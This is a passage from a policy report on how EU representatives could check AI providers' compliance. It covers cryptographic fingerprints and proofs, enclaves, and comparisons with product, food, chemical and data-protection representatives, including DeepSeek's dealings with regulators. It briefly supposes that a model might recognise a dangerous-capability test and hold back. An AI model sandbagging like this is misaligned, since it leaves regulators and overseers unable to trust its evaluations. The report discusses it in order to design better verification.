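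*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this problem for treaties between states. It separates *declared* computing, where inspectors check that models and test results are what their owner claims, from *undeclared* computing, such as unreported work in a known data centre or a hidden one. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Some use the chips' own security features or external monitoring devices. The others rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

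The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sets out a more detailed design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Network taps record the traffic between machines, and the system commits to the records cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. Inspectors then pick records at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection. Such a system could distinguish training from ordinary use and check that a data centre runs only approved models. The design keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup, in case they mature and become the better choice.

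These proposals are for governments. A representative in Tallinn has no right to put a network tap in a Texas data centre or interview its staff, and could not afford to search for hidden data centres.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the representative has to trust | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test | Committed weights and test questions | A score with a proof | Whoever wrote and reviewed the proof software | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary answer |
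| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights, test program and questions | A signed score | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the test program | 70 billion parameters in the survey's figures | From almost nothing to about 15% extra |
| Evidence about training | Training data, checkpoints and random seed | A check of selected training steps | Whoever repeats the steps, or the proof software | 13 billion parameters, with zero-knowledge proofs | Up to about two minutes of proving per 512 tokens |
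| Chips and data centres | Network records, chip data and interviews | An account of what the machines did | Whoever makes and installs the monitoring devices | Still a proposal | Equipment and inspectors at every site |

### An example with a fingerprint

Suppose a provider in California files the fingerprint of a new model with its representative in Tallinn on 1 March. The next day, an expert working for the representative picks 1,000 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Because the provider has already committed to the weights, it cannot retrain the model to do badly on these particular questions.

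An enclave on a rented server runs the test. Its signed statement contains the score, 41%, and the fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the questions. It also contains a random number that the representative chose that morning, so the provider cannot pass off an older statement as a new one. The provider's safety framework requires stronger safeguards above 60%, and the model is well below that.

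The representative now has to show that this result applies to the model Europeans use. It sends 60 short requests from ordinary accounts in several countries, keeps the replies, and then asks the provider to prove that each one came from the committed weights. South and colleagues describe this kind of challenge, in which a provider answers customers immediately and produces a proof only if someone asks.

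If the provider secretly sends a share s of such requests to another model, the chance that all 60 replies still come from the right one is

(1 − s)^60

If the provider were sending 5% of these requests elsewhere, the chance that sixty proofs would all be valid is about 4.6%. Sixty valid proofs would therefore make it unlikely that the provider was sending more than about 5% elsewhere. With FlashProve, sixty proofs would take about eleven minutes on one GPU, and the representative would need no more than that even if the service had a billion users. Unlike the statistical tests of model identity, this method does not need a reference copy of the model.

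This method works only if the provider does not know which replies it will have to prove. Otherwise, it could send only those requests to the right model. The representative also has to decide how to treat honest mismatches, because the whole-number version of the model sometimes ranks a different token above the one the customer received. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check on some replies. If the representative allows for this, a dishonest provider might be able to pass the check with a slightly altered model.

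Enclaves could avoid the mismatch. If the provider served its European customers from enclaves, the hardware could certify which software and weights produced each reply. The representative would not need a whole-number substitute, but would again have to trust the chip maker.

If every check passes, the representative knows that a specific set of weights scored 41% on a specific test, and that most replies to ordinary requests like its own probably come from those weights. It learns this without seeing the weights or relying on the provider's word.

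The representative still knows little about the filters around the model or the hidden instructions that the provider adds to each conversation. These can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Song's design has the provider commit to its hidden instructions as well, which seems a sensible requirement.

The result also goes out of date whenever the model changes, because changing even one weight produces a new fingerprint. A provider that updates its model every two weeks would need a new test each time. The representative could agree to skip small updates, but it would then have to rely on the provider to say which updates are small.

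### When the proof is valid and the model is unsafe

The 41% in the example might be low because the model refused many of the questions, or because it recognised the test and held back. Fine-tuning might raise the score to 70%, above the provider's threshold. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the original weights scored 41%, not that the test was adequate.

The provider could also run twenty tests in private and offer a proof for only the best result. The representative can prevent this by naming the tests in advance and requiring a result for each. If the provider chooses the tests, a proof adds much less, because it shows that the reported score wasn't invented but not whether the provider left out worse ones.

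These proofs apply only to calculations. They can help a representative check compliance with the evaluation duty in Article 55, and perhaps some of the safeguards, but they cannot establish when staff noticed an incident or whether managers ignored a warning.

Bugs in the proof software can also let a false claim pass the check. In 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had found an efficient way for a quantum computer to break a common type of encryption, without revealing the method. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm produced a proof of an even better result by exploiting bugs in Google's code rather than finding a better method. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its own scientific claims.

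FlashProve's developers checked their work unusually carefully. They verified the properties of their protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote a second verifier in Lean to compare with the faster one. But Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Anthropic is also a provider that such a tool might one day be used to check, so its representative would want somebody independent to review the verifier first.

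Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards relies on hash functions, as fingerprints and FlashProve do.

A representative can ask for fingerprints now, without waiting for better proof systems. Computing one for each released version takes the provider almost no effort and does not reveal the weights. If the AI Office later obtained access to the model, it could compare the file it received with the fingerprint from the day of release and catch a provider that had substituted a safer version.

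## How representatives and importers have performed for physical products

Since 16 July 2021, foreign makers of toys, power tools, radio equipment and many other goods have needed a responsible firm in the EU. The requirement comes from Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which governs how European authorities check products. Like Article 54 of the AI Act, it is meant to give officials someone within reach who can produce documents and answer questions. The Commission has already studied the results.

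### The firm behind the label

The regulation calls this firm the responsible economic operator. A manufacturer in the EU fills the role itself. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the role goes to the importer or to an authorised representative with a written mandate. If the product has neither, the role goes to a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs and ships goods for other sellers.

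The operator verifies and keeps the product's documentation, supplies it to the authorities during checks and cooperates in recalls. Article 4 originally applied to products under 18 EU laws, and lawmakers have since added other products, including drones and batteries. Article 4 excluded cosmetics and medical devices because their own laws already required a responsible person in the Union.

Most of what is known about the rule's effects comes from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the implementation of Article 4* (2025). The report relies mainly on a study that the consultancy Deloitte carried out between August 2023 and July 2024. Deloitte surveyed national market surveillance authorities, which inspect products, along with customs authorities, companies and consumer groups.

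Of roughly 1,000 market surveillance authorities in the EU, 118 replied to the survey, and ten of those had never checked a product covered by Article 4. Germany supplied 25 of the replies and France one. Sixty manufacturers answered, fifty of them because Deloitte hired the polling company Ipsos to find them. Only two importers and no authorised representatives took part. The survey therefore shows how the officials who deal with representatives see them. Most of the concrete data is from 2022, the first full year the rule applied.

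### Finding the responsible firm

Inspectors usually check compliance with Article 4 by looking for the operator's name on the product, often while they are checking something else. The authorities in the survey reported 29,745 specific checks of this kind in 2022. In 7% of them, the product carried no operator's name, and in another 5%, the named firm was unreachable or declined responsibility.

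Products sold online did much worse. Between July and December 2023, authorities from eleven member states examined 215 online offers from sellers outside the EU. They asked the foreign company, normally the manufacturer, who its responsible operator was, and received a name in 43% of cases. They then wrote to the firms named, but only 34% of those requests led to confirmation that the firm existed and accepted the role. In the other cases, the name was wrong or the firm did not reply. Of the 215 offers, 31 (14%) counted as compliant.

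The 14% probably underestimates the share of sellers that had an operator, since some of the companies that ignored the first letter may have had one. The inspectors also did not pick the offers at random. But a contact who does not answer is of little use to an authority.

Authorities had a better experience with the operators they could reach. When a product looked non-compliant, 72% of the authorities said operators responded in most or all cases. Those that responded did so on time in 75% of cases and cooperated in 73%. It is unclear whether Article 4 contributed to this. Nearly half of the authorities could not say if it had affected cooperation, while 28% saw no improvement, 21% saw a slight improvement and 4% saw a significant one.

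When authorities were asked which type of operator posed a particular challenge, 17% named authorised representatives, compared with 37% for importers and 35% for fulfilment companies. These figures don't show that representatives perform better, because authorities may meet fewer of them.

The Commission does not report how often operators held genuine documents. The joint check of online offers stopped once a firm confirmed its role, so for some of the 31 compliant offers, the firm might have provided little more than a name and an address.

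### Whether products became safer

The Commission had hoped Article 4 would deter foreign companies from selling non-compliant goods in Europe, because somebody in the Union would now have to answer for them, but it found no clear sign of such an effect. Half of the authorities had noticed no change in the compliance and safety of the covered products compared with other products, and 37% had no opinion.

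The inspection figures are similarly discouraging. Authorities found faults in 12% of their checks on the products the rule now covers, both in 2019, before it applied, and in 2022. Across all products, the rate fell from 11% to 9% over the same period, so products with a responsible operator did slightly worse than average.

These numbers are weak evidence that the rule failed, since inspectors choose what to check. If they got better at spotting suspicious goods, they could have found the same share of faults even while products in general improved. The rule had also been in force for only about a year and a half by the end of 2022. Still, a large effect would probably have appeared in the surveys or the inspections, and none did.

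One reason may be that operators are required to do so little. Some authorities suggested that they should verify the accuracy of compliance information "rather than merely confirming its presence". A firm in Rotterdam that checks whether a toy has a safety file doesn't make the toy safer, though it might help an inspector trace the manufacturer after an accident. Half of the authorities did say that the operators' tasks made market surveillance more effective.

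The rule cost little. About two thirds of the authorities saw no change in their costs. The few manufacturers that gave an estimate put the cost at 1% to 1.5% of what they spend on complying with EU rules, and Deloitte thought such estimates could be too high.

The Commission sees some value in treating a missing operator as a warning sign. If a toy lacks the contact details that the law clearly requires, it may be worth checking whether the toy is also unsafe. Similarly, failing a document check raises the estimated chance of a breach far more than passing one lowers it.

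Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has extended the requirement to products outside the EU's harmonised rules. For these products, the operator must also carry out regular checks, including safety checks against the technical documentation. The operator's role therefore moves from confirming that a file exists towards comparing the file with the product. Article 54 of the AI Act does not require representatives to carry out such checks.

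### What inspectors find in the goods

Authorities also run *sweeps*, in which several countries check the same kind of product at the same time. Some sweeps cover only the information in online listings, while in other coordinated checks authorities examine the goods. *European product act*, Ashton's June 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, gives results for both. Tanti's *Online shopping shake-up* (2026) adds figures for cosmetics and protective equipment, and The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) covers the latest sweep.

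| Check | What the authorities examined | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep announced in July 2025 | Information in marketplace listings | 68% gave the required details of an EU responsible person, and 52% gave those of the manufacturer | Ashton |
| Controls from April to June 2025 | Toys and small electronics offered on four major marketplaces | 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous | Ashton |
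| Coordinated checks in 2025 | Goods bought online from sellers outside the EU | 65% of cosmetics and 60% of protective equipment failed | Tanti |
| Sweep published in September 2026 | Nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products | 42% lacked required details | The Brussels Times |

These rates don't apply to European products in general, because the authorities were checking goods they already considered risky and laboratories tend to receive the most suspicious items. The checks also used different samples, so they can't be combined to work out how many of the dangerous toys had a responsible person in the EU.

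Most listings in the 2025 sweep gave the details of a responsible person, including 81% of those on the largest platforms. But more than half of the toys and electronics that inspectors examined from major marketplaces broke the rules. Protective equipment has been subject to Article 4 since 2021. The requirement for cosmetics is older still, yet cosmetics accounted for 36% of the alerts about dangerous non-food products in 2025, more than any other category, according to Ashton.

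In the 2026 sweep, marketplaces' formal contact points had improved quickly, but their product listings lagged behind. The share of marketplaces that had registered with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, and named a contact for the authorities rose from 53% to 91% in a year. The share that had named a contact for consumers rose from 64% to 100%.

Much of the difficulty comes from volume. Around 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2025, up from 1.4 billion in 2022. Customs officers checked 203 of every million imports for product compliance in 2022 and 82 in 2024. They also cannot look up the responsible operator in the customs declaration, so they have to open the parcel to see whether it names one. The European Commission concluded that this largely prevents enforcement of Article 4 at the border.

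### Testing a toy and testing a model

This problem of volume hardly applies to frontier AI. The AI Office has to track dozens of providers, and could phone every representative in a day or two. Most of the providers are well-known companies that want to keep their European customers. OpenAI or ByteDance cannot easily close and reopen under another name, as an anonymous seller of phone chargers can. The poor record of finding operators for online goods is therefore weak evidence of how AI representatives will respond to regulators.

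The lack of any visible effect on safety is more relevant. If every AI provider appointed a representative who replied promptly and kept a complete file, the AI Office would have what Article 4 was supposed to provide for toys, but the evidence from goods gives no reason to expect that this would make models safer.

Authorities can also test toys themselves, without relying on the representative. An inspector can buy a doll in a shop and send it to a laboratory, which pulls on the eyes to see if they come off and measures the chemicals in the plastic. The inspector needs neither the manufacturer's permission nor its paperwork. If the eyes come off, the inspector knows the doll is dangerous, even if the representative has documented it as safe in a well-organised file.

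Anyone can likewise try out a released model, and the AI Office can do so without asking the representative. But a laboratory knows fairly well how a child might use a doll, and the doll stays the same after the inspector buys it. A hosted model has far more possible uses, and its provider can change it at any time.

Much of what Article 55 requires, such as protecting the model weights and reporting incidents on time, happens inside the company. For physical goods, the closest equivalent to checking these requirements is a factory inspection.

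A hosted AI model is easier to recall than a physical product, unless its weights are public. The provider can withdraw the model from every customer at once, whereas a dangerous toy may stay in a child's bedroom for years after a recall. When a hosted model is recalled, the representative has little to do beyond passing on the message.

### American food importers

Food poses a similar problem, because a laboratory cannot show that a shipment is safe by testing a few packages. If one package in a thousand contains salmonella and the importer tests 60 of them, it will miss the contamination about 94% of the time. The importer therefore needs to know how the supplier runs its factory.

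In the United States, the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, which began to apply in 2017, requires importers to verify that their foreign suppliers produce food to American safety standards. The importer is usually the American owner or buyer of the food. If a shipment has neither when it arrives, an American agent or representative of the foreign owner must agree in writing to serve as the importer. American law can therefore require a local representative to examine a foreign company.

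The importer starts by working out what could go wrong with the food, such as bacteria or an undeclared allergen. It then looks at the supplier's procedures and safety record, and decides how to verify that the supplier controls the hazards. The methods include:

- an audit at the supplier's site;
- sampling and testing of the food;
- a review of the supplier's food safety records.

Importers may use another suitable method. But if the supplier controls a hazard that could cause serious illness or death, the default is an on-site audit before the first import and at least once a year afterwards. An importer that wants to do something else must explain in writing why the alternative would provide adequate assurance.

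The importer can hire an outside auditor or, in some cases, use the results of a recent government inspection. The supplier may test its own food, but it cannot audit itself or review its own records for the importer. Whoever does the verification must be qualified, and their pay must not depend on the result.

For AI, an on-site audit would correspond to inside access, sampling to outside testing, and records review to a document check. Unlike Article 54, the American programme ties the choice among them to the danger. If the EU had a similar rule, a frontier developer's representative would have to send a qualified auditor to the company every year or explain in writing why reading the Model Report was enough. That seems a more useful standard than the word "verify" alone.

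The comparison is limited because food inspectors have long experience of how salmonella gets into a factory and what keeps it out, while the science of testing AI models is young and changes from month to month. Importers also have more leverage, since they can stop buying from a supplier that refuses an audit. A representative works for the AI provider, so its only comparable threat is to resign and tell the AI Office why.

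The programme also depends on importers actually verifying their suppliers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces it, inspects importers mainly by examining their records. In the FDA's food inspections, one of the most common violations has been importers having no verification programme for a food they import. Very small importers, and those that buy from certain small suppliers, face lighter rules and can often rely on a written assurance from the supplier. An AI representative who accepts the provider's word is in much the same position as these importers, but the law singles out the provider's product as especially risky.

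### Only representatives for chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, gives a local representative more to do than Article 4 does. A company outside the EU that makes a chemical can appoint an *only representative* to take over the duties of all the firms that import the chemical from it. Those duties include registering the substance with the European Chemicals Agency, normally once imports reach one tonne a year.

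REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires an "only representative" to have a sufficient background in the practical handling of substances and the information about them. The representative must also keep current records of the quantities imported, the customers who bought them and the latest safety data sheets supplied to those customers. The AI Act has neither requirement for representatives.

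The arrangement can also protect trade secrets. A manufacturer that does not want several importers to know exactly what is in its product can give the details to one representative instead. This has given chemical companies a commercial reason to trust a local agent with sensitive information. AI providers have no such reason, because without a representative they would share their internal records with nobody in Europe except perhaps the authorities.

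An only representative still depends on what the manufacturer discloses, but inspectors can also analyse a sample of the chemical and compare the representative's list of quantities with customs records. National inspectors have run a joint project with customs on registration duties through the Agency's Forum, which covered manufacturers, importers and only representatives.

Customs offices do not record how many operations a developer used to train a model. A representative's own list of model versions, release dates and fingerprints could partly substitute for customs records, but it would be less independent because the information would come from the provider.

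### The European Product Act

The Commission has been preparing a European Product Act to rewrite the rules for goods. The Act would combine a revised Market Surveillance Regulation with the general framework for EU product laws, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). The Commission first planned to propose it in the third quarter of 2026. By early September, the date had moved to 6 October, according to Kroet (2026), who saw a draft and reported on it in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*.

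Tanti writes that when the manufacturer is outside the EU, the draft would require an importer or authorised representative to be legally responsible if the product failed to meet European standards. This is the most important part of the draft for representatives. It would be a large change, because Article 4 now mainly requires the operator to keep documents and cooperate. A representative who could be held responsible for an unsafe toy would have a much better reason to inspect it.

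Under the draft, online marketplaces would have to verify that each product carries either a digital product passport (an electronic record of its identity and compliance) or another record that identifies the manufacturer. Marketplaces that failed in their duties could sometimes become legally responsible themselves. The draft also includes a fee on imports to help fund inspections. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) also mentions centralised enforcement.

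The Commission prepared these changes before finishing its full evaluation of the current regulation, due by the end of 2026. Ashton describes the revision as an immediate response to political concerns. Without that evaluation, it is harder to know whether Article 4's weak results come from the rule itself or from poor enforcement.

Industry groups tend to blame enforcement. Orgalim's *The European Product Act* (2026), a position paper from an association of European technology industries, describes the existing tools as largely unused. Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope support a European market surveillance authority but do not want it to take over all the work of national authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also concluded in April 2026 that the problems lie in enforcement rather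 than the rules.

Consumer groups focus more on the marketplaces. In its checklist *Towards the European Product Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for the Act to make marketplaces liable. In July, 88 organisations made a similar demand in the *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act*, addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president. Their case is strong for goods, because a marketplace is often the only large company in the supply chain that an authority can easily reach. It applies less to a frontier developer that sells directly to customers.

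In *Positionierung zum Vorhaben der EU-Kommission für einen Product Act* (2026), the German retail federation Handelsverband Deutschland calls for stricter requirements for authorised representatives and a duty to register. German retailers have an interest in making business harder for foreign competitors, but the Economic and Social Committee made much the same recommendation, calling for minimum quality criteria for authorised representatives and a public database of them.

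The EU keeps adding new kinds of representative. In November 2026, the Commission proposed that non-EU companies appoint one for consumer law enforcement, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

The committee's two recommendations would be easier to carry out for AI than for goods, because there are so few providers. A public register could list each foreign developer, its representative and the models covered, which would show whether a company such as DeepSeek has appointed anyone. Quality criteria would take more thought, because they would have to establish whether the representative employs or can hire people able to judge a model evaluation.

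## How representatives of foreign digital services have performed

Digital services are a closer comparison for AI than toys or chemicals, because a company can run them from another continent and change them overnight. Since 2018, Article 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has, with some exceptions, required companies outside the EU to appoint a representative if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour. The representative answers letters from the authorities and the public, and keeps the company's records of how it uses personal data. Unlike Article 54 of the AI Act, the GDPR does not require the representative to verify anything.

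DeepSeek is the most useful case because it is an AI developer that dealt with European and South Korean regulators at the same time and treated them very differently.

### DeepSeek and the Italian ban

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most popular in Apple's American store. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to answer, according to the regulator's press release *AI* (Garante, 2025).

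DeepSeek replied the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, the company said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante confirmed that the app had been removed, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in.

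On 30 January, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order lists several breaches, including the lack of a representative, an English-only privacy policy, and a reply that did not answer the main questions. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators worldwide dealt with the company.

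Other European authorities soon began asking questions too. Luxembourg's warned in February that without a representative in the EU, people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights. DeepSeek still did not appoint one until the Greek authority issued a ruling requiring it to. Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority issued interim ruling in investigation into DeepSeek* dates the ruling to 21 May. A week later, DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, in Vienna. The authority closed its investigation the following day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*.

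The appointment came just under four months after the Italian ban. Prighter is also the brand that MiniMax uses for its representative under the AI Act.

### What the representative changed

DeepSeek's privacy policy now lists Prighter as the contact for Europeans who want to see or delete their data, and authorities can write to Prighter in Vienna instead of DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

There is much less evidence that DeepSeek's conduct improved as a result. The largest revision of its European privacy policy is dated 14 February 2025, more than three months before it told the Greek authority about Prighter. That version gave a legal basis for each use of data, listed users' rights and stated that the company stores data in China. Eight months after the appointment, Christakis and Raj could not find a clear way for European users to keep their prompts out of the training data, although Korean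 users had had one since March 2025.

DeepSeek's dispute with Berlin also continued after it appointed a representative. On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China or bring the practice into line with the GDPR. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, a month after DeepSeek named Prighter, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection* paraphrases the commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that a formal appointment does not solve the key problem of what happens to the data.

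Apple and Google left DeepSeek's app in their stores. Christakis and Raj think Berlin may have relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, because the rules on transferring data abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek may therefore have had a better legal case than Berlin's notice suggests, but either way, having a representative in Vienna did not settle the matter.

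The appointment also did not make DeepSeek easy to reach on other subjects. On 2 April 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, tried to notify the company of an investigation into its warnings about *hallucinations* (answers containing false or invented information). DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), a set of commitments it later offered the AGCM, records that the authority received no reply, so it published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June. By then DeepSeek had a representative in the EU, but only for data protection.

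DeepSeek began engaging with the case in late August, when it asked to see the file. It submitted commitments through a law firm in Milan in September, and the AGCM accepted them in December. So DeepSeek could cooperate with an Italian authority through ordinary lawyers once it decided to. The AGCM closed a similar case against Mistral in the same way, accepting commitments without finding a breach, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). Mistral's office in Paris made no visible difference to the outcome.

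### Why South Korea got results faster

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), contacted DeepSeek at the end of January 2025. It had to send an email, because the company had no representative there either. The response was very different from the one Italy received. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had failed to take Korean law into account when it launched, and then made a series of changes:

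- 15 February: it removed its app from the Korean app stores at the regulator's request;
- late February: it appointed a local representative;
- 17 March: it let users keep their prompts out of its training data;
- 28 March: it submitted a privacy policy in Korean;
- 10 April: it stopped sending users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology;
- 28 April: it put the app back in the stores.

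The app returned about ten weeks after its removal. Having a representative probably made the later steps easier, but DeepSeek had admitted fault and withdrawn the app before appointing one.

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the difference between Korea and Europe. One is that the PIPC had a record of tough enforcement. In a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, a penalty an AI developer would fear. Another is that Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. These two are plausible, though outsiders cannot know how the company weighed them.

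Their remaining explanation, a Korean rule tightened in April 2025, is weaker. The rule requires a foreign company with a local business unit to appoint that unit as its representative. Most of DeepSeek's changes came before April, and the rule would not have applied to DeepSeek because, according to AGCM (2025), it has no offices or establishments outside China.

There may also be a more mundane explanation. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and it faced questions from many European authorities at once, whereas in Korea a single privacy regulator told it what to fix. The Greek ruling fits this pattern because it contained one clear demand, which DeepSeek met within a week. Christakis and Raj call the duty to appoint a representative a powerful enforcement lever. The Greek case shows that the duty can get a representative appointed, but not that it works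 for harder demands, such as changing how a company trains its models.

### Companies with nobody in Europe

The day before the Italian ban, Euronews (2025) quoted a commentator who asked how anyone could enforce such a decision against a company with no legal representative in Europe. The Dutch data protection authority had already run into this problem with Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, often without their knowledge. According to Lewis Silkin (2021), the site stated that it had details of more than 350 million people, and Computable reported that about 700,000 of them were Dutch.

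The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021) explains that people had trouble getting their details deleted because the company had no representative in the EU. The authority investigated with nine other European authorities and Canada's. It imposed the fine in December 2020 and ordered the company to appoint a representative. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021), every two weeks of delay would cost the company another €20,000, up to a maximum of €120,000.

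Locatefamily.com would have reached that maximum after twelve weeks, and would then have owed nothing more under the order for failing to appoint a representative. When the authority announced the fine in May 2021, Computable wrote that it was unclear whether the company had appointed one.

When the Dutch authority took similar action against WhatsApp in 2014, under an older law, the company instead set up an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final. WhatsApp had a large European business to protect, as do the American AI developers that now list Irish companies as the providers of their models.

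Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online, has held out for much longer. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it between 2022 and 2024, but it has no office in the EU and disputes that European privacy law applies to it. Britain's regulator, the ICO, fined the company in 2022 and then spent more than three years defending its power to do so. A tribunal ruled in the ICO's favour in October 2025, as Taylor Wessing (2025) reported.

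A representative would have given these authorities somewhere to send their decisions. But a company that rejects the law is unlikely to appoint one, and a fine for not having one is hard to collect from such a company. The duty to appoint a representative works best on companies that have business in Europe that they want to keep. Most frontier AI developers are probably in that group. DeepSeek is a less certain case because its app was popular in many countries where European regulators have no authority.

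### Telegram's representative in Brussels

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform with no establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative and give it the powers and resources to cooperate with the authorities. Telegram, a messaging service based in Dubai, uses a commercial firm in Brussels called European Digital Services Representative. The firm has the same initials as EDSR, the Tallinn representative named by SpaceXAI, but it is unclear from SpaceXAI's summary whether the two are connected.

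Under the Digital Services Act, a foreign platform is supervised by the country where its representative is located. Telegram chose a representative in Belgium, so the Belgian telecoms regulator became responsible for a company with little other connection to the country. A platform can therefore influence which regulator it gets by choosing where to hire a representative. AI developers cannot do this with their general-purpose models, because the AI Office supervises all such models.

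The Digital Services Act also has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission supervises these platforms directly. In 2024, Telegram reported a number just below this threshold. Its representative could pass the figure on, but checking it would require the company's own records, as with the AI Act's computing threshold.

Telegram's best-known policy change came in September 2024, when it said it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, if they made a valid legal request. Telegram already had a firm in Brussels acting as its representative, but the arrest of its founder, Pavel Durov, by French police a month earlier probably influenced this change more than any letter to that firm. The arrest was part of a criminal investigation outside the representative's role, so the firm had not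 failed in its duties.

### South Korea's domestic agents

Since 2019, South Korea has required large foreign online companies to appoint representatives, called *domestic agents*, for privacy matters. Members of the National Assembly later complained that some agents shared an address with other foreign companies' agents and seemed to exist mainly on paper.

A shared address is weak evidence that a representative is a sham, because companies that use the same commercial representative will share its address. A better test would be to send each representative a difficult question and time how long head office takes to answer. If the representative can only forward the question, the regulator could just as well email the company directly, as the PIPC did with DeepSeek.

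The April 2025 tightening of the rule addresses part of this problem, because a company's own Korean subsidiary can call colleagues at head office and has assets in the country. But like any subsidiary, it is better placed to get answers than to check them independently.

South Korea has since extended the idea to AI. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires an AI company with no address or office in the country to appoint a domestic agent if its revenue or number of users exceeds limits set by decree. The company must make the appointment in writing and report it to the science ministry. The agent has three tasks:

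- submitting the results of the company's safety measures, which the Act requires for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power;
- asking the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", the Act's category for uses such as medicine and hiring;
- supporting the company's safety measures for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents about them are current and accurate.

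For the most powerful systems, the Korean agent only has to hand over the company's results, not verify them. This is a more modest duty than the one in Article 54, but an agent with no access to the model can perform it. The agent's duty for high-impact systems is more demanding, because it must check that the documents about them are accurate.

A company that fails to appoint an agent faces a fine of up to 30 million won. That is roughly what the Dutch authority threatened to charge Locatefamily.com every two weeks, and it is very little for a large AI developer. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines under the Act, so the penalty has not yet really been tested.

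### Checking what the company says

DeepSeek's dealings with regulators include several claims that somebody had to check, and they differ in what the check required.

The easiest problem to find involved children. DeepSeek's terms barred users under 14, but the PIPC found that the service did not check users' ages at sign-up. Anyone with a phone, including a representative, could have discovered this in a few minutes. DeepSeek added an age check during the inspection, and the PIPC asked for follow-up tests to show that it worked.

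It was harder to find out what the app recorded. DeepSeek stated in its original privacy policy that it collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms". On 9 February 2025, South Korea's intelligence service also said that the app collected this data. But DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written this part of the policy before deciding what data to collect, and that it had never collected such data. It then changed the policy.

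DeepSeek's explanation may well be true. Companies copy broad wording into privacy policies, and the intelligence service may have relied partly on DeepSeek's policy. To check the explanation, a representative would have needed to examine the app and the data it sent, or DeepSeek's servers.

DeepSeek also made statements to two Italian authorities that appear to conflict. In January 2025, it told the Garante that it had not entered the Italian market. In September, it told the AGCM that its web chat had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. A lawyer could argue that both statements are true, because a website can be accessible in a country without the company having entered its market. But a representative who kept copies of everything its client told the authorities would notice the apparent conflict and could ask about it.

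DeepSeek promised the AGCM that it would provide permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and terms of use in Italian. It also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering low-quality material out of its training data, rewarding the model for more reliable answers during later training and giving priority to authoritative sources in web searches. This last commitment is much harder to check. DeepSeek had to file a report within 90 days showing that it had carried out the commitments.

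Anyone can confirm the warnings by opening the website. A tester could also ask the same few thousand factual questions before and after the changes and count the false answers. If the number fell, the model would have improved on those questions, but the tester would not know whether better data, different training or better web searches had caused it. The report on DeepSeek's promise to filter its training data comes from DeepSeek itself, and to confirm the filtering, somebody would have to inspect the data or the records of how the company prepared it.

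## Who pays the representative and who is liable

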